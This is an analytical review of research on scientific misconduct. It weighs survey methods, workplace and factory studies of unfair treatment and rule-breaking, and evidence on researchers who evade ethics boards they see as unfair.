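There is a lot of room for such differences, because admission rates vary with the way researchers ask. In a meta-analysis of surveys, Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled scientists' answers about whether they had ever fabricated, falsified or altered data:

| Surveys included | Number of surveys | Admitted it (95% confidence interval) |
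|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 1.97% (0.86–4.45) |
| Only those using the words "fabrication" or "falsification" | 4 | 1.06% (0.31–3.51) |
| Only those using these words and sent by mail | 3 | 0.64% (0.25–1.63) |

The intervals overlap, but a regression across 15 surveys also linked both the blunt wording and the use of mail to lower rates. These are comparisons between different surveys, so differences in who took part may explain some of the gap.

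Fanelli argues that scientists systematically underreport their own misbehavior, and cites a survey of biomedical trainees in San Diego. Only 4.9% said they had modified results, while 81% said they would select, leave out or invent data to get a grant or a publication. The gap between these figures doesn't measure lying, because many trainees had probably not yet had occasion to modify results, and "select" covers some legitimate choices.

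Fanelli's highest admission rate for a single question about questionable practices was 33.7%, and the average across 20 questions was 9.5%. Brooker and Allum cite the higher figure as the share of scientists who admitted to at least one practice, and contrast it with the "more modest" 12.5% in a later meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues. Most of that contrast comes from comparing a maximum with a pooled estimate, since Fanelli's average is close to the later figure.

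According to Brooker and Allum, John, Loewenstein and Prelec gave psychologists an anonymous survey with incentives for telling the truth, and estimated rates of up to 100% for some questionable practices. Brooker and Allum add that such estimates can be exaggerated, citing a critique by Fiedler and Schwarz. One mistake is to confuse the use of a practice with its prevalence, which Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) describe as common in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* If every psychologist has left out an inconvenient measure in one of fifty studies, all of them have used the practice, but it affects only 2% of their studies.

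Another method protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. In the simplest version of randomized response, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads mark "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher can still work out the overall rate:

share who misbehaved = 2 × share who marked "yes" − 1

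In one form of randomized response, respondents privately flip a coin and mark "yes" if it lands heads, but answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 52% mark "yes", about 4% have misbehaved. Fanelli reports that one survey of economists used the method on part of its sample and, against expectations, got no more admissions than with direct questions. Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a form of randomized response for all their respondents and estimated that in the past three years 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified data. Earlier surveys had put misconduct at about 2–3%. The method may have drawn out more honest answers, but the earlier surveys also covered other countries and decades.

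The method's drawback is that its estimates are less precise. The Dutch estimate for fabrication has a margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points. If the same number of people had given the same answers to a direct question, the margin would have been about ±0.5 points.

Randomized response adds noise to the answers, which makes the link with injustice harder to estimate. When Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked directly about questionable practices, fairer treatment went with less misbehavior (odds ratio 0.91). When they used randomized response to ask about fabrication and falsification, the odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.38. The two results concern different behaviors, and the second interval is wide enough to include 0.91, no link, or a considerably stronger link, so they don't show that the link disappears once people can answer safely.

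A better test would ask everyone the same question about the same behavior. A randomly chosen half of the sample would answer directly, and the other half would answer using randomized response or with an incentive to tell the truth. If scientists who feel unfairly treated report more misbehavior only because they are more candid, the link between perceived injustice and reported misbehavior should be weaker in the second group.

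### Who replies

About half the scientists who received the 2002 questionnaire did not return a usable copy. In the Dutch survey, the response rate was 21% at the institutions where the researchers could calculate it. Low response does not by itself create a link between injustice and misbehavior. If aggrieved scientists reply more often than contented ones, and offenders reply half as often as honest people in both groups, the odds ratio stays correct. Trouble starts when the two tendencies interact. Suppose again that 30% of each group has misbehaved, but that aggrieved offenders are as keen to reply as their honest colleagues, perhaps because they want to explain themselves:

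| | Aggrieved | Contented |
|---|---|---|
| Honest scientists who reply | 420 of 700 (60%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| Offenders who reply | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Offenders as a share of replies | 30% | 18% |

Here the odds ratio is 2, although everyone who replied told the truth and the groups do not differ.

Martinson's team suspected that offenders were less likely to reply. This again supports their view that the true rates are higher, but the missing replies could still distort the link between perceived injustice and misbehavior. Gopalakrishna and colleagues respond to the same concern about their own survey by saying that their main findings agree with those of similar surveys. This agreement is not very reassuring, because the other surveys probably missed the same sort of people.

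Tijdink and colleagues took more practical precautions. Their invitation referred to achievement, motivation, personality and scientific success, so people with a grievance or a guilty conscience had less reason to opt in or out. They also sent non-responders a 15-second questionnaire asking why they had declined. Even so, they analyzed answers from only 32% of the people whose invitations did not bounce. The 65% response rate in their paper is the percentage of people who started the survey among those who opened the email.

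The most informative check for non-response bias would be to follow up a random sample of a few hundred non-responders with phone calls and offers of payment. If perceived injustice is as strongly associated with misbehavior among those who then respond as among the original respondents, non-response probably does not explain the association.

### Why mediation in one survey does not show the order of events

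Martinson and colleagues proposed that unfair treatment puts scientists in a worse mood, which leads them to misbehave. Their faculty survey measured everything at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that perceived unfairness correlates at 0.4 with negative affect, that negative affect correlates at 0.3 with misbehavior, and that unfairness correlates at 0.12 with misbehavior. The proposed chain fits perfectly, because 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Two other accounts fit just as well:

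- Misbehavior makes scientists anxious and guilty, and in that state they judge their departments harshly.
- Some scientists are gloomy by temperament, which makes them both see more unfairness and misbehave more.

Each account implies the same three correlations, so no statistical test on those correlations can choose between them, however large the sample.

The direction of causation is also unclear for academic rank. Tijdink and colleagues tested whether certain personality traits help people reach senior posts, where they then misbehave more. Full professors had an average misbehavior score of 6.4, compared with 3.6 for PhD fellows. But scientists who habitually cut corners may publish more and win promotion because of it.

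### Designs that would show what comes first

Whether perceived injustice precedes misbehavior matters for policy. *Publishing Laboratory Research in AMJ*, an editorial in a management journal, stresses that causal relationships are especially important in applied sciences, where a theory may inspire interventions. If scientists misbehave first and feel unfairly treated afterwards, fairer grant panels may be worthwhile in themselves but will not improve conduct.

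A longitudinal study could question the same scientists once a year for three years. Each time, they would say how fairly they feel treated (U), how much negative affect they feel (N) and how much they have misbehaved since the last questionnaire (M). With subscripts for the year, the main equations are

M₂ = a × U₁ + b × M₁ + error

U₂ = c × M₁ + d × U₁ + error

Coefficient a indicates whether people who felt more unfairly treated in the first year misbehaved more over the next year than others with the same record of misbehavior. Coefficient c indicates whether people who misbehaved came to see more unfairness. Both coefficients could be positive. To test the role of emotion, researchers would check whether perceived unfairness in the first year predicts negative affect in the second, and whether that affect predicts misbehavior in the third, adjusting for earlier levels of each.

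*A Longitudinal Study of the Predictors of Perceived Procedural Justice* followed Australian university staff over time, which shows that perceived fairness can be tracked in universities. Misbehavior is harder to track because researchers must match each person's answers across years without learning who they are, for example through a code that only the respondent knows. The most aggrieved scientists may also leave science between questionnaires. Even with repeated surveys, a change that affects both fairness and conduct, such as a budget cut, could make it look as if one caused the other.

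A randomized trial would address more of the rival explanations. Suppose several ethics boards agree to vary how they communicate refusals, without changing the decisions themselves. Half the refused researchers, chosen at random, get the usual short letter, and the other half get a full explanation and a meeting with the board. A year later, auditors who do not know which researchers got which treatment compare what each researcher did with what the board had approved. Random assignment would spread personality, competition and past misbehavior about evenly between the groups, and the audit would not depend on anyone's willingness to confess or return a questionnaire.

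If 15% of researchers circumvented the board after a short letter and 12% did so after an explanation and a meeting, such a trial would need about 2,000 refused researchers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experiments that manipulate unfairness on a smaller scale are much easier to run, but they usually have to measure hypothetical misbehavior or study people who are not scientists.

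## Vignette studies and evidence from other workplaces

Researchers who study misconduct use vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical cases, to ask scientists what they would do. This is less threatening than asking what they have done. In one such study of biologists, those who thought their universities were unfair were no more likely than others to say they would misbehave. In studies of other workers, however, employees who feel unfairly treated report more rule-breaking. In a few experiments, changing how people were treated also changed how much they stole or cheated.

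### Biologists and hypothetical misconduct

The result on biologists comes from *Perceptions and Predictors of Questionable Research Practices in the Biological Sciences* (2016), presented at that year's meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In the study, 429 biology faculty at 107 universities (a 40% response rate) read about researchers doing questionable things and estimated the probability that they would do the same. They also rated how wrong each act was, how likely it was to cause harm, the chances of detection and sanctions, and how fairly their university allocated resources.

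The average probabilities were low: 15% for overlooking a collaborator's overbilling for clinical work, 11% for quietly deleting a senior colleague's suspicious data to avoid a disagreement, and 7% for not telling the ethics board about a change in the sample. Ratings of wrongness predicted the answers best, while perceived fairness did not predict them. Biologists who rated an act one standard deviation more wrong gave a probability 0.25 to 0.58 standard deviations lower, depending on the scenario. The difference was 0.10 to 0.22 for ratings of harm, and expected shame and other consequences also mattered in some scenarios (0.14 to 0.26). The researchers concluded that institutional factors may have little effect and that training should stress the harm these practices can do. However, wrongness predicted the answers more strongly than harm did, which better supports training that stresses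 that the practices are wrong.

*Perceptions of research misconduct* (Gordon and Harton, 2015) describes what appears to be the pilot for the same survey, with 72 faculty members. Respondents said whether resources reflected their effort and contributions. They also said whether procedures were unbiased, consistent, accurate and ethical, and whether they could influence or appeal decisions, which covers all six of Leventhal's criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated procedures at 4.26 for their departments and 3.22 for their universities. The university ratings had a standard deviation of 1.33, so opinions differed a good deal. If the biologists in the main survey differed as much, a lack of variation does not explain why fairness predicted nothing.

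### Weighing the null result against the surveys

A sample of 429 gives about a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, but only about an 18% chance of detecting one of 0.05, the approximate size of the link in the Dutch national survey. The null result is therefore good evidence that fairness has no large effect on what biologists say they would do, but it is hardly any evidence against a small effect.

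The analysis may also have hidden part of any effect of unfair treatment. Unfair treatment might lead scientists to see rule-breaking as less wrong, and so to break more rules. If the researchers tested fairness and wrongness in the same model, they compared people who judged an act equally wrong, which would have excluded this part of the effect.

Differences between the samples explain less. The biologists came from both master's and research universities, whereas the 2006–2007 faculty survey covered only top-tier institutions. But the biologists' answers did not differ by type of university, and both surveys asked people about their own institutions.

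The outcome measures differ more. Martinson's team asked about things scientists had done, perhaps while angry about a lost promotion. A scientist reading a vignette is probably calm, which matters because strain theory gives anger the main role in explaining misbehavior. The scenarios also describe tempting situations rather than unfair treatment, so readers have to apply their own grievances to someone else's situation. A vignette experiment could include unfair treatment and vary it at random, and researchers have planned one about ethics boards.

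Answers to vignettes also depend heavily on the scenario. In Gordon and Harton's pilot, biologists and social scientists read different scenarios. Biologists gave an average probability of 7.7% for writing a self-serving peer review, and social scientists gave 61.7%. The different scenarios are a likelier explanation than chance because the gap is about nine times its standard error, though Gordon and Harton suggest that a larger sample might produce different results.

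The fairness questions in the biologists' survey were about resources. A biologist who resents how her university hands out laboratory space has no particular reason to hide a new group of participants from the ethics board. We can therefore learn little from the null result about people who feel wronged by the board itself.

The vignette result counts slightly against one rival explanation of the survey findings, that aggrieved scientists are more candid. If they were, they should also have reported higher probabilities of misbehaving in the vignettes, although people have less to confess when a question is hypothetical.

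### Wrongness, shame and the fear of sanctions

An earlier study, *Rational Choice and Moral Decision-Making in Research* (Gordon, 2014), examined in more detail what predicts answers to vignettes. It analyzed replies from 581 psychology and sociology faculty members at 40 US research universities, who read nine scenarios about untenured researchers under pressure to publish.

In one scenario, a researcher evades an ethics board. Dr. Cedar, who studies aggression in schoolchildren, gets disappointing early results and decides to add adolescents. Frustrated that the change may need another review, Cedar does not tell the board and uses the consent forms it approved for the younger children. The table compares this case with three others.

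| Scenario | Average probability of doing the same | Judged it wrong or very wrong | Average expected chance that administrators or an oversight committee would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a senior colleague as an author to gain favor | 39.1% | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| Keeping quiet about a collaborator's undisclosed industry ties | 17.5% | 77.7% | 22.6% |
| Changing the sample without telling the ethics board | 8.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% |
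| Fabricating data | 3.5% | 93.8% | 15.7% |

In all nine scenarios, people who judged the act more wrong said they were less likely to do it. People who expected to feel more shame and embarrassment also said this in eight of the nine. The expected chance of detection mattered in only one scenario. Expected sanctions, such as censure or dismissal, mattered in three, including the one about the ethics board. In that scenario, respondents who saw nothing wrong in Cedar's conduct were less likely to copy it if they expected harsher sanctions, but expected sanctions made no difference among those who thought it very wrong.

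Gordon did not measure fairness and recommended that later studies include perceptions of distributive justice, but the results suggest how unfairness could lead to evasion. Each step down the five-point wrongness scale raised the stated probability of copying Cedar by about 7 percentage points. If a board's arbitrary demands moved a researcher two steps, from "very wrong" to the middle of the scale, the probability would rise by about 14 points, which is more than the overall average of 8.7%. The risk of sanctions would also begin to matter to her. This explanation depends on unfair treatment changing moral judgments of this kind, which nobody has shown.

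The order of Gordon's questions is another reason for caution. Respondents first gave the probability that they would do the same and then rated how wrong the act was. Someone who has just admitted a 40% chance of adding an undeserving author has a motive to rate it as less wrong. Self-justification could therefore explain part of the link between rated wrongness and intention.

### How much a good reason excuses

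In *Grounds for Ambiguity*, 107 NIH-funded principal investigators each judged two versions of 18 research practices, one with a sound reason for the practice and one with a poor reason. A sound reason made practices more acceptable, especially the 12 that earlier research had classed as ethically ambiguous. Participants found those 12 defensible when the reason was sound.

Some pairs differ only in the scientist's reason. In one, a principal investigator refuses to share raw data with a coauthor, either to keep the findings to himself or to protect participants' confidentiality. But in at least five of the 12 ambiguous pairs, the scientist with the sound reason also discloses something that the other scientist conceals. In the poor-reason version of one pair, a researcher presents an unexpected result as one she had predicted, while in the other version she says she had not predicted it,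 which is honest reporting. The experiment therefore overstates how far a reason alone can excuse a practice. It is particularly uninformative about evasion, which always involves concealment.

The scientists' reasons were protecting confidentiality, saving funds or having a mentor who did the same. None was a grievance, such as unfair treatment by the panel, and it is still unknown whether scientists would accept that as an excuse.

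### Fairness and misbehavior in ordinary jobs

Psychologists have studied perceived fairness far more among ordinary employees than among scientists. They have examined how it relates to outcomes including counterproductive behavior, meaning deliberate acts that hinder an organization's goals, such as theft, sabotage and abuse of colleagues.

Cohen-Charash and Spector (2001), in *The Role of Justice in Organizations*, combined 190 samples with 64,757 people and found that counterproductive behavior was mainly related to procedural justice. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, the 2013 meta-analysis, had more studies to draw on and found almost no difference between the kinds of justice. They split interactional justice into explanations and respect:

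| Perceived fairness of | Correlation with counterproductive behavior |
|---|---|
| Procedures | −0.23 |
| Explanations | −0.23 |
| Outcomes | −0.22 |
| Respect | −0.20 |

The correlation of −0.23 between perceived fairness of procedures and counterproductive behavior comes from 30 samples with 6,455 people. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, if an employer split its workers into two equal halves by how fair they think its procedures are, about 57% of the half who see less fairness would be above the median for counterproductive behavior, against 43% of the other half. The groups differ noticeably, but perceived fairness would be a poor way to identify offenders. A correlation of 0.05, as in the Dutch survey of researchers, would give about 52% and 48%.

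The comparison with the Dutch survey is rough because workplace scales include gossip and lateness as well as serious offenses, and because the Dutch researchers adjusted for competition and pressure. Still, the gap is a reason not to apply the workplace figure directly to scientists.

Most of these workplace studies have the same weaknesses as the surveys of scientists, including the possibility that personality explains the link. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* (Fernández-del-Río, Castro and Ramos-Villagrasa, 2022) measured both personality and perceived justice in 613 employees, whom university students had recruited among people they knew. Employees with more Machiavellian (manipulative) personalities saw less procedural fairness (a correlation of −0.24) and admitted more behavior that harmed the organization (0.22). That trait alone would produce a correlation of 0.24 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05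 between unfairness and harmful behavior. If scientists resemble these employees, Machiavellianism could account for the whole Dutch link, but it could account for only about a quarter of the link among the employees, which was 0.19. Employees who saw less procedural fairness still reported more harmful behavior when the study held Machiavellianism and three other personality traits constant.

*CORRELATES OF EMPLOYEE THEFT*, a survey at 18 fast food restaurants with a theft problem, tested fairness and moral judgment together. Procedural justice and employees' views of how deviant theft is both helped predict theft, while distributive justice, interactional justice and job satisfaction did not. Fairness can therefore help predict misbehavior even when moral judgment is taken into account, though it seemed not to among the biologists. But the restaurant employees reported theft they had observed,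 so the people who felt unfairly treated may not have been the thieves.

### Police officers who disregard policy

Counterproductive behavior is a broad category, and most of it is unlike evading a review. Reynolds and Helfers analyzed responses from 1,080 police officers below supervisory rank, all members of an officers' association in a southern US state. One of their items was more specific: "I purposely disregard organizational policies or procedures when the opportunity arises." The word "purposely" excludes honest mistakes, which many items in the surveys of scientists do not.

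Officers reported how often they disregarded policy on a scale where 1 means never, 2 rarely and 6 most of the time. The average answer was 1.50. Officers who thought their department less fair were more likely to admit to disregarding policy. The fairness score was the sum of the answers to six statements, each with six possible answers. If an officer answered every statement one step lower than a colleague, for instance "disagree somewhat" instead of "agree somewhat", her odds of disregarding policy rarely, as opposed to never, would be about 1.2 times her colleague's. Her odds of disregarding it often, as opposed to never, would be about 3.3 times as high.

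Reynolds and Helfers describe the effect as not substantial because each point of fairness changed the odds only a little. But the scale runs from 6 to 36, so small changes per point add up. The results for frequent violations rest on few officers, since the average was only 1.50. The paper's figures for the most frequent violators are also inconsistent, presumably because of a misprint.

The same officers reported using rules, policies or laws against the administration much more often, with an average of 2.83, and those who saw less fairness also did this more. Aggrieved officers therefore seem to exploit rules more readily than they break them. A scientist could similarly answer every query from an ethics board with a complaint about procedure.

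The survey has clear limits as evidence of evasion. Reynolds and Helfers give accepting a free cup of coffee and running personal errands on duty as examples of disregarding policy. These acts are small conveniences and do not require the officer to deceive a committee that is examining her plans. The survey's response rate was only 31%. It also measured fairness and conduct at the same time, so an officer who ignores policy may have come to see the department as unfair after getting into trouble for it.

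### Pay cuts and theft in three factories

To rule out that kind of reversal, somebody has to change how people are treated and then observe what they do. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, had an unusual opportunity to study such a change. A manufacturer that had lost two large contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. A third plant, which the lost contracts did not affect, kept its normal pay.

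The company president spent about 90 minutes explaining the pay cut at one of the two affected plants, which was chosen at random. The president showed charts of the firm's cash flow, said that the cut would avoid layoffs, expressed regret and answered questions for an hour. At the other plant, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving for another meeting.

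Headquarters staff, who did not know the hypothesis, measured unexplained inventory losses each week. Workers also filled in anonymous questionnaires about whether their pay was fair.

| During the pay cut | Full explanation | Brief explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory missing without a known reason | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Perceived fairness of pay (20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
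| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Before the pay cut and after it ended, the three plants had similar rates of missing inventory. Workers at the first two plants lost the same share of their pay, so lost income alone does not explain why more inventory went missing where the explanation was brief. The study also avoids two problems with the surveys. Its results did not depend on workers admitting to theft, and earlier theft could not have caused the pay cut or the way managers announced it.

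One detail fits the theory less well. Workers who got the full explanation for the pay cut rated their pay about as fair as workers whose pay had not changed, yet more inventory went missing at their plant (5.7% against 3.7%). Either the questionnaire did not capture some of their resentment, or the loss of income led to some theft without any sense of injustice.

The study's main weakness is that each treatment had only one plant. Randomly assigning two plants cannot balance the differences between them, and the company chose which plant would be spared the pay cut. Greenberg acknowledges that the plants may have differed in their norms about stealing or in how much workers trusted management's promise that the cut was temporary. The statistical tests used weekly theft figures, so they show that the gap was larger than normal week-to-week variation, but not that another pair of plants would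 behave the same way.

The explanations also differed in length, information, regret and the rank of the speaker, so an organization hoping to repeat the success could not tell from the study which of these mattered.

Greenberg could not trace missing items to individuals. Twelve of the 52 workers at the plant that received the brief explanation quit during the pay cut, and they may have taken tools when they left, which would mean that the same people responded both openly and covertly. Alternatively, workers who could find other jobs may have resigned while those who could not stayed and stole, which would mean that people turn to covert responses when they lack an open one.

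### Later experiments on unfair pay

Nobody appears to have repeated the factory study directly. Its recordings no longer exist because the company insisted on destroying them. *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut* (Coviello, Deserranno and Persico, 2020) is the closest later study. A US call center in effect cut its sales workers' pay by raising their targets. Compared with other workers, some of those affected quit, while others generated abnormally high customer refunds, apparently by selling customers the wrong items on purpose. Because the refunds hurt the workers as well as the firm, they look more like retaliation than an attempt to recover lost income, which fits strain theory better than equity theory. The researchers did not vary how managers explained the cut, and that variation was the most informative part of Greenberg's design.

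*Analyzing the Aftermath of a Compensation Reduction*, by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, found a milder reaction when a sales firm cut commissions by 18%, reducing median take-home pay by 7%. The most productive workers became more likely to leave, but effort hardly changed. Workers who had expected the firm to be fair reacted no differently from the rest. The study looked at effort and resignations, not theft or cheating, but it shows that people do not always respond to a pay cut by working against their employer.

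Laboratory experiments give better control over what people experience. In *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) tested how information and personal treatment affected theft by underpaid participants. According to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, a short summary for psychology students, those who got a curt explanation of their pay were more likely to take more money than they were due. This supports the factory result, although both results come from the same researcher.

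In another experiment, Rick, John and Loewenstein paid people either 5 or 25 cents for each answer they reported getting right. Only some participants knew there were two rates. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* reports that when the rates were public, people paid 5 cents cheated more often than those paid 25 cents. Financial incentives alone would predict the opposite, since each false claim earned the lower-paid group a fifth as much. Equity theory predicts this result because people can resent a higher rate only if they know about it.

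Competition can also cause misbehavior without any unfair treatment. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 call-center workers, paying people based on their performance relative to one another caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Many rewards in science also depend on relative performance. Experiments have shown that both unfairness and competition can cause misbehavior, but not how much each contributes to it among scientists.

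### From factory theft to research misbehavior

Studies that manipulate how fairly people are treated make it more plausible that unfair treatment can cause people to break rules, but factory workers are not necessarily a good model for scientists. The workers in Greenberg's study were 28.5 years old on average and had been with the company for about three years. A worker who stole a tool risked a job he might have left anyway, while a scientist who falsifies data can lose a career that took decades to build.

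The victims also differ. The workers stole from the company that had cut their pay, but a scientist who feels cheated by a grant panel and invents data mainly harms the people who rely on the results, and one who deceives an ethics board may harm the participants. In Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis, procedural fairness had a weaker link with harmful behavior aimed at coworkers (−0.16) than with harmful behavior aimed at the organization (−0.23). The first figure comes from only six samples and the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that people with a grievance against an organization may be less likely to harm bystanders than to harm the organization itself.

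Theft may also be easier to justify than fabricating data. Greenberg cites research on dock workers who regarded stealing from exploitative employers as a legitimate addition to their wages. Few scientists would probably describe invented data that way, and 94% of Gordon's respondents judged fabrication wrong or very wrong. Only 64% thought the same of changing a sample without telling the ethics board. If unfairness works by making an act seem justified, it would more easily lead scientists to consider evading a review than fabricating data.

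Scientists also benefit from evading a review because they get to do the study, so some would evade even a board they considered fair. Greenberg could use the plant with no pay cut, where 3.7% of inventory still went missing, to estimate how much theft would occur without that grievance. A similar estimate for ethics boards would require comparing researchers who are equally eager to do a study but whose boards have treated them differently.

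## Researchers who evade ethics boards they consider unfair

An ethics board can stop a study before it starts, so a researcher who resents the board may also gain by evading it. Of the cases social scientists have studied, this is the closest to a hazard review. In *The IRB paradox* (2005), the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argued that boards that protect participants too zealously may push some investigators into deceiving the board. Researchers' own accounts show that this happens, but much less is known about how often, or whether researchers do it because the board treated them unfairly or because they didn't get the answer they wanted.

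### How zeal might encourage deceit

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argue that some investigators deliberately deceive ethics boards they see as unfair, and that the boards rarely find out. This may leave participants less protected than they would have been under a more moderate board. They propose that boards treat investigators fairly and without bias, which they expect would make investigators more willing to cooperate.

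In an interview for *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), Keith-Spiegel put more weight on how boards treated researchers than on how strict they were. She thought the institutions most at risk were those whose boards combined draconian demands with arrogance and apparent incompetence. She also thought researchers react so strongly because their research is part of who they are, an explanation that resembles the group-value account.

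Keith-Spiegel and Koocher had also asked a national sample of federally funded investigators what they wanted from a board. Qualities related to fairness ranked highest, and protecting participants ranked seventh. Investigators may still care about participants but assume that any board will protect them, and so give higher ratings to the things that boards often get wrong.

### What the anonymous accounts show

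The 2005 paper includes accounts of investigators who felt mistreated by their ethics boards and deceived them. Some withheld or distorted information that they expected the board to object to. Others started collecting data before they had approval, or never applied for it. The investigators complained of slow reviews, petty objections and arrogance. In the most serious case, an investigator whose study had failed two appeals submitted a paper based on fabricated data and falsely reported following the board's requirements, so a right of appeal does not always prevent deceit.

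The two psychologists describe the origin of the accounts differently. Keith-Spiegel said she became interested after hearing stories about social and behavioral researchers at various institutions. In Relias Media's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions*, Koocher described an anonymous mail survey of psychologists and federally funded investigators. More than 1,000 questionnaires went out, about 400 to 600 people replied, and some phoned to offer their stories. The two may be describing different accounts. Relias Media calls the case of the invented data an "adapted scenario", so the published details may differ from what happened.

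One true account is enough to establish that researchers sometimes evade boards, and the accounts also show how these researchers justify it. But they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because nobody knows how many other respondents had deceived a board without saying so. Secondhand stories can also make one incident look like several. *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* (Wynn, 2011) found that only a minority of ethnographers had a horror story of their own about a board, but many of the others told a colleague's story.

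The accounts also cannot show that fair treatment would have prevented the deceit. Some of the callers might have deceived any board that stood in their way and come up with the grievance afterwards. Testing this would require comparing them with people who felt wronged but obeyed the board, and with people who evaded a board they considered fair, perhaps to save time. Neither group had much reason to call in with a story about an unfair board.

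### An experiment on sympathy for offenders

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also planned an experiment. According to the grant summary on Grantome, social and behavioral scientists would read a vignette about an investigator who commits misconduct after dealing with a board. The board would act justly in some versions and unjustly in others. For all three kinds of justice, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher predicted that readers would rate the misconduct as less serious and feel more sympathy for the offender when the board was unjust.

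They do not appear to have published the results. Grantome lists only the 2005 paper as a product of the grant. Keith-Spiegel described the outcome in her 2006 interview but gave no figures. She said participants felt much more sympathy for the investigator when the board had treated him badly, although they still disagreed with what he did.

The prediction about sympathy therefore seems to have held. The interview does not cover ratings of seriousness, which matter more for predicting evasion because someone can feel sorry for an offender without becoming more likely to copy him. In Gordon's vignette study, people who judged an act less wrong said they were more likely to do it themselves.

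It is also unclear how the researchers made the comparison. Keith-Spiegel refers to participants who "felt" that the investigator had been treated unfairly. If the analysis grouped people by this feeling rather than by the version they had read, the result is weaker, because readers who already disliked ethics boards would tend to see more unfairness and to sympathize with the offender.

### How often researchers break board rules

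In the 2002 survey, 7.6% of NIH-funded scientists admitted to circumventing minor human-subject requirements, but the question did not distinguish deceit from carelessness. Reisig, Flippin and Holtfreter (2021) developed a more specific measure, a scale of perceived ethics-board violations. They asked 242 faculty members at research-intensive US universities how common and how serious particular violations were. *New Data on IRB Members' Perceptions of Violations* (2022) reports that respondents thought the most common violations were failing to store data properly and failing to keep project records. (Despite the title, the study surveyed faculty, not board members.) Respondents also considered these violations relatively serious. Reisig had expected social, natural and applied scientists to differ in how common they thought violations were, but found no differences.

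Bad record keeping is rarely a way of evading a board. The list also includes starting data collection before approval, which is closer to evasion, but the scale measures what faculty believe about researchers in general, not what they have done themselves. Such beliefs probably understate deceit, because colleagues are less likely to notice that a researcher has successfully misled a board than that one keeps messy records. The scale also does not measure how fair people think their board is, so by itself it cannot test Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's argument.

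Wynn's survey of 315 ethnographers, mostly in English-speaking countries, covered both fairness and compliance. About three quarters always or usually sought ethics approval, and 13% never did. Some of the 13% had no ethics review to evade, since 14 respondents came from universities without one.

When Wynn asked why people did or did not apply, only 12 (4%) said they had not applied because review was too daunting, tedious, inconvenient or unreasonable. Another 11 said review would not make their research more ethical. Dissatisfaction was far more common, with 39%, for example, disagreeing that the review procedure was reasonably efficient. Most people who disliked the process evidently went through it anyway, and 60% of respondents said they applied because they had to. Some feared they would otherwise be unable to publish or get tenure. This fits Agnew's view that strain is less likely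 to lead to rule-breaking where social control is strong.

Few of the ethnographers thought boards were unfair. Forty-eight percent agreed that boards treat researchers fairly and 37% were neutral, which leaves at most about 15% who disagreed. Wynn recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and suspected that people with memorable experiences of boards were more likely to respond. The figures also cover only researchers who skip review, not those who apply and mislead the board.

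### Does fairness go with compliance?

The closest thing to a direct test is Tartaro and Levy's (2015) survey of members of the Academy of Criminal Justice Sciences, reported in *IRB Requirements and Review Processes*. The survey asked about seven practices in research on people, and nearly all respondents said they complied. Those who were more satisfied with their board had lower odds of breaking its rules. Liddle and Brazelton earlier found a similar link among researchers in psychology departments.

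Busy researchers deal with the board more often, so they have more occasions both to resent it and to break its rules. Tartaro and Levy adjusted for how much research people did, but the rule-breaking may still have come before the dissatisfaction. Nearly everybody complied, so the link between the two must rest on a small number of offenders.

The bigger problem is that researchers can be satisfied with a board that isn't fair. A researcher whose board approves everything within a week will be satisfied and have nothing to evade, even if the board never reads the proposals. Tartaro and Levy suggest that boards may be able to improve compliance by increasing satisfaction. But the easiest way for a board to please researchers is to ask less of them, which could leave participants worse off even if every researcher complied.

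Other research has not tested the link. The 2006–2007 faculty survey asked about fair treatment by regulatory bodies, but the published summary gives no separate result for it. Klitzman, a psychiatrist who interviewed board members and staff, wrote in *From anonymity to "open doors"* that future studies should examine whether boards' efforts to ease tensions improve researchers' compliance. Holtfreter, who helped develop the violation scale, has since studied procedural justice. In *Treat me fairly now or I will commit misconduct later*, Geoghan and Holtfreter (2024) combine it with strain theory and argue that fair evaluations could reduce misconduct by graduate students. They propose a model for others to test but do not test it themselves. The model also concerns how authorities in graduate education judge students, not how ethics boards judge studies.

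### Does evasion show that boards lack legitimacy?

In *More Than Cheating* (2012), Spellecy and May, two bioethicists who had served on ethics boards, went further and argued that if evasion is common, the system of review may be partly at fault. They borrowed two ideas from the philosophy of law. One is that people cannot follow rules that are contradictory or that nobody has made clear to them. The other, which they admitted is controversial, is that the legitimacy of a system of rules depends partly on whether the people under it show, by complying, that they accept it. They did not condone cheating or claim that flaws in the system justify every case of it.

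The first idea explains some violations well, such as when a researcher honestly misjudges whether her study needs a full review. It explains evasion less well, because someone who hides part of a study from the board can usually guess what the board would say.

The second idea needs evidence that evasion is widespread. Spellecy and May relied partly on the 2002 survey, which cannot show this. Even if evasion is widespread, researchers could be doing it simply because nobody is watching, as many drivers speed on an empty road without doubting that the state may set speed limits.

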